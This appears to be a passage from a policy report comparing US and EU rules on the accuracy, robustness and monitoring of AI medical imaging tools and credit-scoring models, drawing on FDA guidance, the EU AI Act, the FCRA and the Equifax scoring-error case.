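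The protocol also covers how, after release, the maker will inform users, revise the label, watch for worse results in particular groups of patients and, if necessary, return to the previous version. The FDA suggests that makers explain how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the legal criteria for an adverse event.

**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others. For example, retraining an X-ray tool for a new scanner might make it worse on the old one, and two updates that are harmless on their own might cause problems together.

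Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker must check that each change is listed in the plan and that it has followed the protocol exactly. Otherwise, it will usually need a new submission. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, which is close to the hospital's tool, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves those images up the radiologist's queue. Its maker may raise the sensitivity and add new X-ray machines, because both changes are in the plan. But if the maker retrains the model on the same images to detect a collapsed lung as well, it needs a new submission, even though the new function is just as accurate as the old one. In another example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but needs a new submission because it has to use a different method of establishing the right answers.

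Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a device may become "adulterated" or "misbranded" if the maker departs from its plan. Selling such a device is illegal, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

The main advantage of a plan is speed, since a maker can correct drift without waiting months for a decision. The drawback is that the FDA judges the method in advance and does not review the result of each update before patients encounter it. Makers do not have to have a plan, or use one they have, but going without one does not reduce drift and makes it slower to fix.

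### What must makers and hospitals report?

American law relies mostly on reports of harm, while the MDR also requires makers to look for problems.

| Duty | United States | EU (MDR) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Makers must investigate complaints and correct faults. They must run studies after sale only if the FDA orders them or makes them a condition of approval. | Makers must actively collect and analyse data on every device's performance. They must update their safety reports at least yearly for Classes IIb and III and every two years for Class IIa. |
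| Report harm | Makers have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths and serious injuries. | Makers have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 if it seriously threatens public health. |
| Recall | Usually voluntary. Makers must report most safety-related recalls to the FDA within 10 working days, and the FDA can order a recall. | Makers must report a safety-related correction or recall, beforehand unless it is urgent. National authorities can order one. |

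Reports of individual harm are a poor way to detect drift. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even when it works as advertised, so only the rate of missed cancers, not a single case, can show that something has gone wrong. The American Hospital Association (AHA) told the FDA in a letter that the agency's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injury or death. The AHA suggested adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients on whom hospitals use the device.

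The MDR fits the problem better. It counts a "deterioration" in a device's performance as an incident, and makers must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not serious. But someone at a hospital has to notice the individual errors before the maker can count them.

The FDA could fill part of the gap by using section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets it order makers of certain devices to collect and analyse data after sale. But Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) reports that the FDA has said this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly.

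### How often do makers recall AI devices?

In the United States, a software patch or corrected instructions can count as a recall, so a recalled product may stay in hospitals.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it examined (4.8%). The median time from authorisation to recall was 1.2 years. The true median is probably longer, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall.

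The study found reports of clinical performance studies for 505 of the 903 devices, but for only 13 of the 43 that makers later recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported study and 7.5% for the others. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 950 devices. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, which were concentrated among products without reported clinical validation. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also lists missing information on clinical performance among the factors most strongly associated with recall.

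Testing on patients may well prevent some recalls, but these studies can't show that it does, because they only observed what makers did. Companies that publish clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. The three sets of devices overlap heavily, so their results are not independent. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. These companies may sell worse products, or they may simply have more users to find faults and more staff to handle a recall. Recalls also can't measure drift, because a decline in accuracy that nobody notices doesn't lead to a recall.

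### Who should do the monitoring?

Many hospitals do little to monitor the accuracy of their predictive models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 61% of those had checked a model's accuracy on their own data. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have done so. The hospitals reported this information themselves, and a single check is much less than continuous monitoring.

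Hospitals also have only a rough idea of how often AI goes wrong. ECRI surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, and 9% (about 11 people) said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey gives no error rate because nobody counted the correct outputs. Respondents most often encountered "ambient scribes", which draft notes from conversations with patients and are mostly not medical devices.

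Hospitals therefore want others to do more of the monitoring. The AHA suggests that the FDA could require makers to monitor their devices, with anything from occasional retesting to continuous surveillance depending on the risk. The provider groups in Vaidya's report make the same case for generative AI. Cost is a strong argument for this approach, because a maker can build one monitoring system for all its customers, whereas 500 hospitals would each have to build their own.

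The maker of an AI medical device usually lacks the confirmed diagnoses it most needs to monitor the device's accuracy. The vendor of an X-ray tool, for example, has the image and the model's output, while the CT scan and the eventual diagnosis stay with the hospital. If the legal duty to monitor shifted to makers, hospitals would still have to supply those diagnoses. Makers also have a commercial reason not to search too hard for a decline in their own products.

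Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes periodic retesting in which the hospital doesn't see the maker's code and the maker doesn't see patients' data. It would reserve monitoring of results in actual use for devices whose outputs are inherently unpredictable. The proposal would save money, but it would monitor too few devices. The X-ray tool in the example above always gave the same output for the same image, and it still drifted when the hospital bought a new machine.

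The only realistic way for small hospitals to detect such problems is to pool their data. Ten clinics with 100 X-rays each could together detect a problem that none could detect alone, at least if they had all made the same change. Someone has to organise this, and the FDA has paid for a first attempt in the United States. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

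*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit American hospitals into an advisory group until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish evaluations and interactive dashboards. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to a Taiwanese news report (康, 2026). When Schabacker first described the contract in November, he did not give its value or name any hospitals.

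If the 12 months begin only after recruitment ends, the full results will not arrive before spring 2028. The project creates no new duty to report or fix anything. Its findings will depend on which hospitals join, and those with enough staff to take part probably already monitor their tools best.

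## What level of accuracy and robustness does the EU AI Act demand?

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no number. Developers must choose and justify a level for each system. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to help them, but that work is late, which is partly why the EU has postponed the duties.

### Why are both systems high-risk?

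An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

The X-ray tool is high-risk as a product. Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, including the MDR. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. The MDR requires this assessment for devices in Class IIa and above. Most Class I software is not high-risk because its makers certify it themselves.

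Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. This entry does not cover loans to companies. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, draft guidelines from the European Commission define evaluating creditworthiness as assessing whether a person can and will pay for credit or services. This definition seems broad enough to include a phone company's checks on customers before it gives them a monthly contract.

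The same entry exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. A program that looks for forged payslips would be exempt, but the lender could not exempt its scoring model by adding a fraud check to it. The Act also lets some developers argue that their Annex III system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as the lender's does.

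The notified body that assesses the X-ray tool under the MDR will also check it against the AI Act. The lender will assess its own model, so nobody outside the company has to check its figures before it starts scoring applicants, though authorities can investigate afterwards. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What does Article 15 require?

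The duties of accuracy and robustness are in Article 15, which has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Systems must also perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle", so a tool that was accurate when a hospital bought it, but became less accurate after the hospital replaced its X-ray machine, could breach the Act.

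Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

Paragraph 3 requires the developer to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This helps a hospital compare products. It helps borrowers much less, because a lender that builds its own model writes the instructions for its own staff, and the Act does not require it to show them to applicants.

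Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings. Developers may use backups and fail-safe plans. If the X-ray tool's server fails, for example, the images should go into the ordinary reading queue instead of being lost.

The same paragraph covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Suppose the lender's model wrongly rejects most applicants from one town. Those people get no loans, so they can't show that they would have repaid them, and the next version learns from data that includes few borrowers from the town. Developers must remove or reduce this risk in systems that "continue to learn" after release. A lender that retrains its model by hand once a year has the same problem, but might argue that its model does not continue to learn.

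Paragraph 5 covers attacks by unauthorised outsiders. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against people who:

- tamper with the training data (data poisoning) or with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning)
- design inputs to cause a mistake (adversarial examples)
- try to extract confidential information
- exploit other flaws in the model.

This is more specific than the American rules for connected devices, which do not mention manipulated images. It is less clear whether paragraph 5 covers a loan applicant who moves borrowed money into an account just before applying, because the applicant is trying to change the output without breaking into any system.

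Under a 2026 amendment (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), systems that meet the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting those of Article 15. This is of little use for medical AI or credit scoring, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and applies to products on the market, not to a model that a lender builds for itself.

Article 15 is unusually technical among the Act's rules for high-risk systems. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits those rules into 87 requirements. Only 27 (31%) directly address a risk specific to AI, such as biased data or adversarial inputs, and the other 60 concern procedures and documents. In Article 15, six of the eight requirements address an AI-specific risk. The exact shares are open to question because the four people who sorted the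 requirements were all AI specialists from the same institution and agreed least about which ones belonged in the AI-risk category, but a developer could clearly spend most of its compliance budget on paperwork.

### Who decides what is accurate enough?

In its request for technical standards, the Commission said that accuracy in the Act means how well a system performs the task it was designed for. It distinguished this from "statistical accuracy", by which it meant only the share of predictions that are correct. (The ICO uses the same phrase more broadly, for the accuracy of a model in general.)

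Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that measuring accuracy in this wide sense involves four choices that look technical but are partly moral: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result to accept.

The Manchester hospitals' X-ray tool shows how much depends on the balance. Prioritising 41 findings instead of 18 raised its sensitivity by 6.5 percentage points and lowered its specificity by 27.3. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 X-rays show cancer. The wider setting would then catch 6.5 more cancers and raise about 2,700 more false alarms:

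2,700 / 6.5 ≈ 415 false alarms for each extra cancer

Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm of a delayed diagnosis, the cost of follow-up scans and the number of radiologists available, so a statistician can't tell from the ratio alone whether 415 is too many. If the maker reported only the share of correct results, the narrower setting would look much better, at 90% against 63%, because that metric counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

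The choice of data matters just as much, because existing customers are easier to score than new applicants. The Act requires developers to list their metrics, explain why those metrics are suitable, and give results for the relevant groups of people. It also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data to look for bias.

Legislators have good reasons not to put a number in the law. A minimum sensitivity of 90% would be too low for some diseases and unattainable for others, and a developer could reach it by flagging almost everybody. EU product law often states only the result a product must achieve and leaves the details to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that this approach has worked for many traditional products, but think it is harder to apply to AI, where experts often disagree about which errors are acceptable. The drawback for patients and borrowers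 is that the company that profits from the system also chooses its level of accuracy.

### What would a robust model look like?

Robustness has a precise definition in mathematics, though it covers only part of what the Act means. A model f is locally robust at an input x₀ if every input within a distance ε of x₀ receives the same classification as x₀:

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

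Here x₀ might be an X-ray or a loan application, and ε is the largest change that the model should be able to ignore.

Suppose the lender uses only income (i) and debt (d), each measured in standard deviations from the average, and approves an applicant if 3i − 4d + 1 is above zero. An applicant with i = 1 and d = 0.5 scores 2. The distance from this applicant to the boundary between approval and refusal is the score divided by the length of the vector (3, −4):

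2 / √(3² + 4²) = 2 / 5 = 0.4

A combined change in income and debt of less than 0.4 standard deviations will not change the decision. An applicant who scores 0.05 is 0.01 from the boundary, so a rounding error could turn an approval into a refusal.

For simple models like this one, the distance can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. It is much harder to find for a large neural network, although mathematical methods can sometimes prove that no input within ε changes the result.

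Local robustness is useful against small errors and subtle attacks, but it isn't a sufficient test, because a model that refused everybody would pass it and still be useless. Any model that approves some people and refuses others will have some possible applicants right next to the decision boundary, so the lender can't require the same ε for everybody.

The numerical distance between two inputs is also a poor guide to whether their meaning differs. If a patient stands slightly to the left, nearly every pixel of the X-ray changes, but the radiologist sees the same lungs. One new missed payment may be a small numerical change in a credit file, yet it should sometimes alter the decision.

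Finally, some problems are not small changes to one input. A server failure, for example, does not change the input at all. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the examples of feedback loops and a new X-ray machine, which can change how every image looks. A model could be locally robust on every image from the old machine and still fail on images from the new one.

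Testing for changes in conditions means running the model somewhere else or at a later date. Basar and colleagues in effect did this for medical images by comparing four hospitals, and Brunholm and colleagues did it for credit by trying their models on later borrowers. The X-ray tool's sensitivity for lung nodules differed by 25 percentage points between the best and worst hospitals, a gap that a single declared accuracy figure would not show. The best credit model's AUC fell by only 0.01, but it faced an easier test, since all the borrowers were existing customers of one bank. Neither study checked whether someone could deliberately deceive the model.

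In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) conclude that a developer must say which aspect of performance should stay stable, and under which changes. For CT scans, the changes might include a different scanner, a larger patient or a lower radiation dose. For a lender, they might include a recession or missing bank records.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 15 into a list of checks. An assessor would look for stress tests with extreme cases, monitoring for drift, deliberate attempts to break or deceive the system, backup components, a way to hand control to a person, and calibrated probabilities. The list does not specify what results are good enough.

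### Can equally accurate models disagree about one person?

A lender could meet a target for overall accuracy and still treat individual applicants arbitrarily. Developers' choices, such as which past cases to use and how complex to make a model, can produce models that are right equally often but wrong about different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose a lender builds three models and tests them on 100 past borrowers:

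| Borrowers | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Right | Right | Right |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 6 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Each model is wrong about 10 borrowers, so all three are 90% accurate. But for 18 borrowers, the answer depends on which model the lender happens to choose.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose measuring this with a conflict ratio. The developer collects models whose accuracy is within a set margin of the best one. If n₁ of them predict default for a given person and n₀ predict repayment, the ratio is:

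min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the example, it is 1/3 for the 18 disputed borrowers and 0 for everyone else. The four borrowers that every model misclassifies also have a ratio of 0, so agreement between models does not show that they are right.

One of the several data sets tested came from COMPAS, an American system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. More than two million simple decision trees scored within five percentage points of the best one on a measure that combined accuracy with simplicity. For 52% of the people, at least one tree disagreed with the others. Sampling 500 models revealed conflicts for 48%, so a developer would not need to build millions.

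The 52% figure overstates the problem. A different prediction from just one tree among two million counts as a conflict, and the five-point margin is generous, since few lenders would regard 85% and 90% accuracy as equal. The share of people with a ratio near 0.5 would be more informative. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that organisations using a system send these people's cases to a human instead of relying on the model.

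They also argue that conflict ratios would help developers comply with the Act, which mentions accuracy for "specific persons". The full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", and the instructions for use need to include this information only "when appropriate". A developer could reasonably read this as a duty to report results for groups, such as patients under 50, not for every individual. The researchers acknowledge that the Act doesn't explain how to choose the persons, and that their advice to users of these systems goes beyond current law.

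Even so, many lenders could run the check quickly, because simple credit models take little time to train. It would take longer for a large imaging model. Human review will help only if the reviewer has relevant information that is missing from the file, such as a recent pay rise.

### Where do the technical standards stand?

The Commission has asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general duties into technical standards. Companies do not have to use them, but once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the duties it covers.

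The draft standard for Article 15, prEN 18229-2, should explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. CEN and CENELEC planned to finish the standards for high-risk systems in 2025, then expected results in the second half of 2026. In May 2026, Schnitzer and colleagues described the work as unfinished.

Tamponi and colleagues found that the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, a technical report that outlines methods for testing neural networks. The report is of little use to a lender that uses logistic regression. They propose a general standard for shared terms and principles, more detailed standards for particular fields, and a public collection of tests that developers could add to as methods improve.

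Specialised standards would probably make tests easier to compare. If every maker of chest X-ray software had to report results on the same types of scanner, hospitals could choose between products more sensibly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even specialised standards would settle which errors are acceptable. For example, a standard could require makers to report how many false alarms their software raises for each extra cancer detected, without specifying whether 415 is too many.

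### When do the duties begin?

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other Annex I products. The stated reasons are delays in standards and in the appointment of national authorities.

Systems on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new duties unless their design changes significantly. The amendment applies this rule to each type and model, not to each copy. If a company sells its X-ray tool to one hospital in July 2028, it can keep selling the same version to others for years, though the tool must still comply with the MDR. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

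The rule lets companies avoid redesigning products that work well, but it may discourage improvements. A maker that discovers drift in an old tool might hesitate to rebuild the model if the new version would have to meet the whole Act. The effect will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change in design, which the amendment does not specify.

### Should medical devices be exempt?

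In December 2025, as part of a wider revision of the MDR, the Commission proposed to exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements by moving the device laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, the EU has to write similar duties into each product's own law, and Article 15 does not bind their makers until it does.

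Device makers argue that they would otherwise have to prove much the same thing twice. The MDR already requires clinical evidence, sufficient accuracy, risk management and monitoring after sale, and a notified body checks the X-ray tool. A second set of requirements adds paperwork and costs, and could delay useful products.

Critics of an exemption reply that the MDR was not written for systems that learn from data. It has no specific rules on unrepresentative training data, feedback loops or data poisoning. If an exemption took effect before the EU added such rules, a lender's scoring model would face stricter AI requirements than software that looks for cancer.

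The same question held up the amendment that postponed the deadlines. COBALT reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but could not agree on the products in Annex I. They reached one by 7 May, according to Finance Connect's *EU agrees simplified AI rules to boost innovation and competitiveness* (2026). Medical devices stayed in Section A, and only machinery moved to Section B.

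In the amendment's preamble, Parliament and the Council argue that the Act adds to product law without duplicating it, because it addresses risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on models. As a concession to manufacturers, they also require the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which of the Act's duties can be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on avoiding duplicate work. It must also request standards that let manufacturers comply with both laws together.

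This compromise suits medical devices better than a full exemption would. The makers' complaint is convincing for accuracy and risk management, where the two laws overlap heavily, but much weaker for poisoned data and feedback loops. However, moving a product to Section B need not reduce protection. For machinery, the amendment requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law that must apply by 2 August 2028. A similar guarantee for medical devices would address many of the critics' concerns.

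The revision of the MDR is still pending, so the exemption could return. If Parliament and the Council adopt it before August 2028, Article 15 may never apply directly to the hospital's X-ray tool.

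## How accurate must a credit score be?

Neither the United States nor the EU sets a minimum accuracy for credit scores. American law is much stricter about the data behind a score. Credit bureaus must work to keep each person's file accurate, and the person can dispute mistakes. The score's predictive accuracy is mostly the lender's own concern, since the lender loses money when borrowers default.

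### What must a credit bureau do to get the facts right?

The main American law on credit files is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. It requires a bureau preparing a report to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. The standard applies to procedures, so a bureau with reasonable checks does not break the law merely because one report is wrong.

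In one case, a jury found that TransUnion, one of the three national bureaus, had acted unreasonably and breached the Act by comparing only first and last names before labelling people as possible matches to a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2021, however, the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case could claim damages for the inaccurate label, because TransUnion had not sent the other people's reports to any business in the period at issue.

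Most people rely on the dispute process instead of the courts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, investigated how Equifax, another national credit bureau, handled disputes. The table compares the steps the law requires with the findings in the CFPB's *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025). Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

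| Step | Deadline | What the CFPB found at Equifax |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer disputes an item, free of charge. | None | People who complained online could choose from fewer than a quarter of the codes for describing a dispute. |
| The bureau sends the dispute, with all relevant information, to the "furnisher", usually the lender or debt collector that supplied the item. | 5 business days | Some notices went out late, and some descriptions were cryptic or garbled. |
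| The bureau reinvestigates, considers everything relevant that the consumer sent, and deletes or corrects an item that is wrong or that it can't verify. | 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information in the meantime | In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without any review. |
| The bureau sends the consumer the result and a revised report. | 5 business days after it finishes | Some letters stated both that an item was accurate and that Equifax had deleted it. |
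| The bureau may restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies it, and must tell the consumer. | 5 business days after restoring it | A deleted debt could reappear when its owner sold it to another collector. |

Equifax processed about 765,000 disputes a month, so it automated almost everything. The company that had supplied the disputed information, called the furnisher, typically received one or two numeric codes, perhaps a short note, and any supporting documents from the consumer. It replied with a two-digit code and had no way to explain what it had checked. Equifax's staff never looked at most of the documents that consumers uploaded. A borrower with a letter proving that a debt was settled could therefore lose the dispute if the furnisher confirmed its own mistaken record.

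Consumers also have little recourse against furnishers. Under the FCRA, they generally can't sue a furnisher for reporting a wrong fact, only for investigating badly after they dispute it through a bureau. In 2022 the CFPB published a circular on what a reasonable investigation involves, but Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists it as withdrawn. The duty to investigate remains because it is in the statute.

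### How common are errors in credit files?

The best American evidence dates back to 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed a study for Congress. In that study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their reports from all three national bureaus with a trained helper and disputed the errors that might matter to a lender. The researchers then compared the consumers' scores before and after the bureaus responded.

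- 26% found at least one potentially important error.
- 21% got a bureau to change at least one report.
- 13% saw a score change.
- 5.2% rose into a better risk category, which could have meant a cheaper loan.

These figures describe people, each with up to three reports, so the error rate per report is lower. The last figure is probably the most useful, since a misspelt former address may not affect a loan. It may still be too low, because the FTC counted only errors that the bureaus agreed to change. In the FTC's 2015 follow-up with 121 people whose disputes the bureaus had not fully accepted, 84 still believed their reports contained an error.

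Newer surveys by the group Consumer Reports found more errors. In 2021, 34% of about 6,000 volunteers reported at least one mistake, but only 11% reported one in their account information. In a 2024 survey of more than 4,000 people, 44% reported a mistake and 27% a serious one. These surveys don't show that files have got worse since 2012, because the participants volunteered, and people who already suspect a mistake are more likely to check. Also, nobody verified the errors as the FTC did.

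### The Equifax coding error

A score can also be wrong even when the credit file is accurate. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated scores for lenders. As a result, until 8 April some scoring models calculated time-based inputs, such as those about late card payments, from a fixed date instead of the current one.

An Equifax spokesperson told National Mortgage News that the information in people's credit reports did not change (*Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*). A borrower who checked their report during those three weeks would have found nothing to dispute.

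Published counts of the affected scores differ because they measure different things. In May 2022, National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* reported that the inputs to about 12% of scores may have been wrong. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more. The CFPB counted only scores that were too low, and found that more than 600,000 people lost at least 10 points, including 139,000 who lost at least 25. Scores that rose by 25 points or more could account for the difference between the two 25-point counts.

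What a 25-point error does to an applicant depends on how close they are to the lender's cut-off. Take the online lender's applicant with a 4% risk of default, which means odds of 24 to 1 that they will repay. Suppose the lender refuses anyone above 6%, and its score works on a common kind of scale where every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. If an error takes d points off the score, the odds become:

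24 / 2^(d/20)

| Points lost | Odds of repayment | Implied risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 to 1 | 4.0% | Approve |
| 10 | 17 to 1 | 5.6% | Approve |
| 25 | 10 to 1 | 9.0% | Refuse |

The applicant is about 12 points above the cut-off, so losing 25 points turns an approval into a refusal. Someone 40 points above it would still get the loan, though perhaps at a higher interest rate. So it is plausible that, as Equifax argued, few people received a different decision. The CFPB said that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Neither published a count of refusals.

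In January 2025 Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty. According to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the company had put "test code" into a live scoring server. The penalty also covered failures in handling disputes, but even if all of it were for the coding error, it would come to no more than $25 for each person who lost 10 points or more. New York State reached a separate settlement of $725,000. National Mortgage News reported Equifax's estimate that the error had lowered the scores of about 76,000 New Yorkers, so the settlement came to less than $10 each. Equifax also reimbursed dozens of lenders and insurers that had compensated their customers.

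The CFPB treated the wrong scores as a breach of the duty of "maximum possible accuracy", so it reads the FCRA as covering scores that a bureau miscalculates. Applying the FCRA to scores that a bureau calculates correctly with a poor model would be a much bigger step. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on the CFPB's reading.

A simple test would probably have caught this error. Before releasing new code, a bureau can score the same files with the old and new versions and investigate any difference it did not intend.

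### Who checks that a score predicts well?

American bank supervisors oversee the accuracy of credit scores as part of "model risk". From 2011 their main guidance was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators describe good practice in three parts.

**Conceptual soundness** concerns how the developer built the model. Someone with enough expertise and independence to object should examine the data, the assumptions and the choice of method. The regulators call this "effective challenge". For a credit model, a reviewer might ask why it uses a person's email provider, or whether borrowers from a boom year can represent those in a recession.

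**Outcomes analysis**, which includes back-testing, compares predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank made 5,000 loans with an average predicted risk of 4%, so it expected 200 defaults, but 260 borrowers defaulted. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would typically move the total by about 14, so a gap of 60 would point to a faulty model. But recessions make many people default together, so the bank would have to find out whether the model had ranked borrowers badly or the economy had got worse.

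**Ongoing monitoring** looks for drift. A model that predicts default within 12 months takes at least a year to back-test, so lenders also watch for earlier signs. A common one is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now (aᵢ) with the share when the developer built the model (eᵢ):

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose 20% of applicants used to fall in the lowest score band, 50% in the middle and 30% at the top, and the shares are now 30%, 50% and 20%. The population stability index, which measures this shift, is 0.08. Many lenders treat anything below 0.1 as stable, even though in this example the lowest band has grown by half. The index also can't show whether the model is wrong, because the new applicants may really be riskier.

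A bank should do all this for models it buys as well, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The bank can still compare the vendor's scores with its own borrowers' defaults.

The regulators do not say what results are good enough. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) turns the older guidance, which it treats as still in force, into measurable tests. A model's AUC would have to compare well with an approved benchmark, and the average gap between its predicted and actual default rates would have to stay below a limit. This would make checks more consistent, but a supervisor would still have to choose the limit.

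A larger gap in this oversight is that it can miss people who are wrongly refused credit. A back-test includes only borrowers whom the bank approved, so a model that rejects thousands of people who would have repaid can easily pass. The regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are losses and bad decisions by the bank, so a wrongful refusal counts only if the bank notices the lost business.

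### Which lenders fall outside the guidance?

Even large banks do not have to follow SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they face significant model risk.

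One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance also excludes generative AI. In autumn 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for AI. It covers credit decisions but focuses mainly on generative models and on agents, which can take actions themselves.

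State regulators may fill some of the gap for smaller banks. They supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September 2026 their umbrella organisation published questions about AI that examiners can ask.

The hypothetical online lender is not a bank, so the federal guidance does not cover it. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), contains the nearest thing to a legal standard for the lender's predictions. A lender that uses an applicant's age in a scoring model must have a "demonstrably and statistically sound" system. It must develop and validate the model by accepted statistical methods, using data on both good and bad borrowers, and revalidate it periodically. The rule sets no minimum AUC, and a lender can avoid these requirements by leaving age out of the model.

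### Why do scores predict less well for people with thin files?

A thin file contains few accounts or little history, so it gives a model little information. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants would repay. If they all have long credit histories, a good model might separate most of the 90 from the other 10. If their files are nearly empty, it can do no better than give everyone a 10% risk of default. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of them do default, so checking calibration alone would not reveal that a lender with a 6% cut-off would refuse all 100, including the 90 who would repay.

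In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of the American mortgage market, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used credit scores were noisier predictors of default for minority and low-income borrowers. The main reason was limited information in those borrowers' credit files, such as thin credit histories. How well the model fitted each group mattered much less. In their simulations, making the scores equally precise for everyone cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

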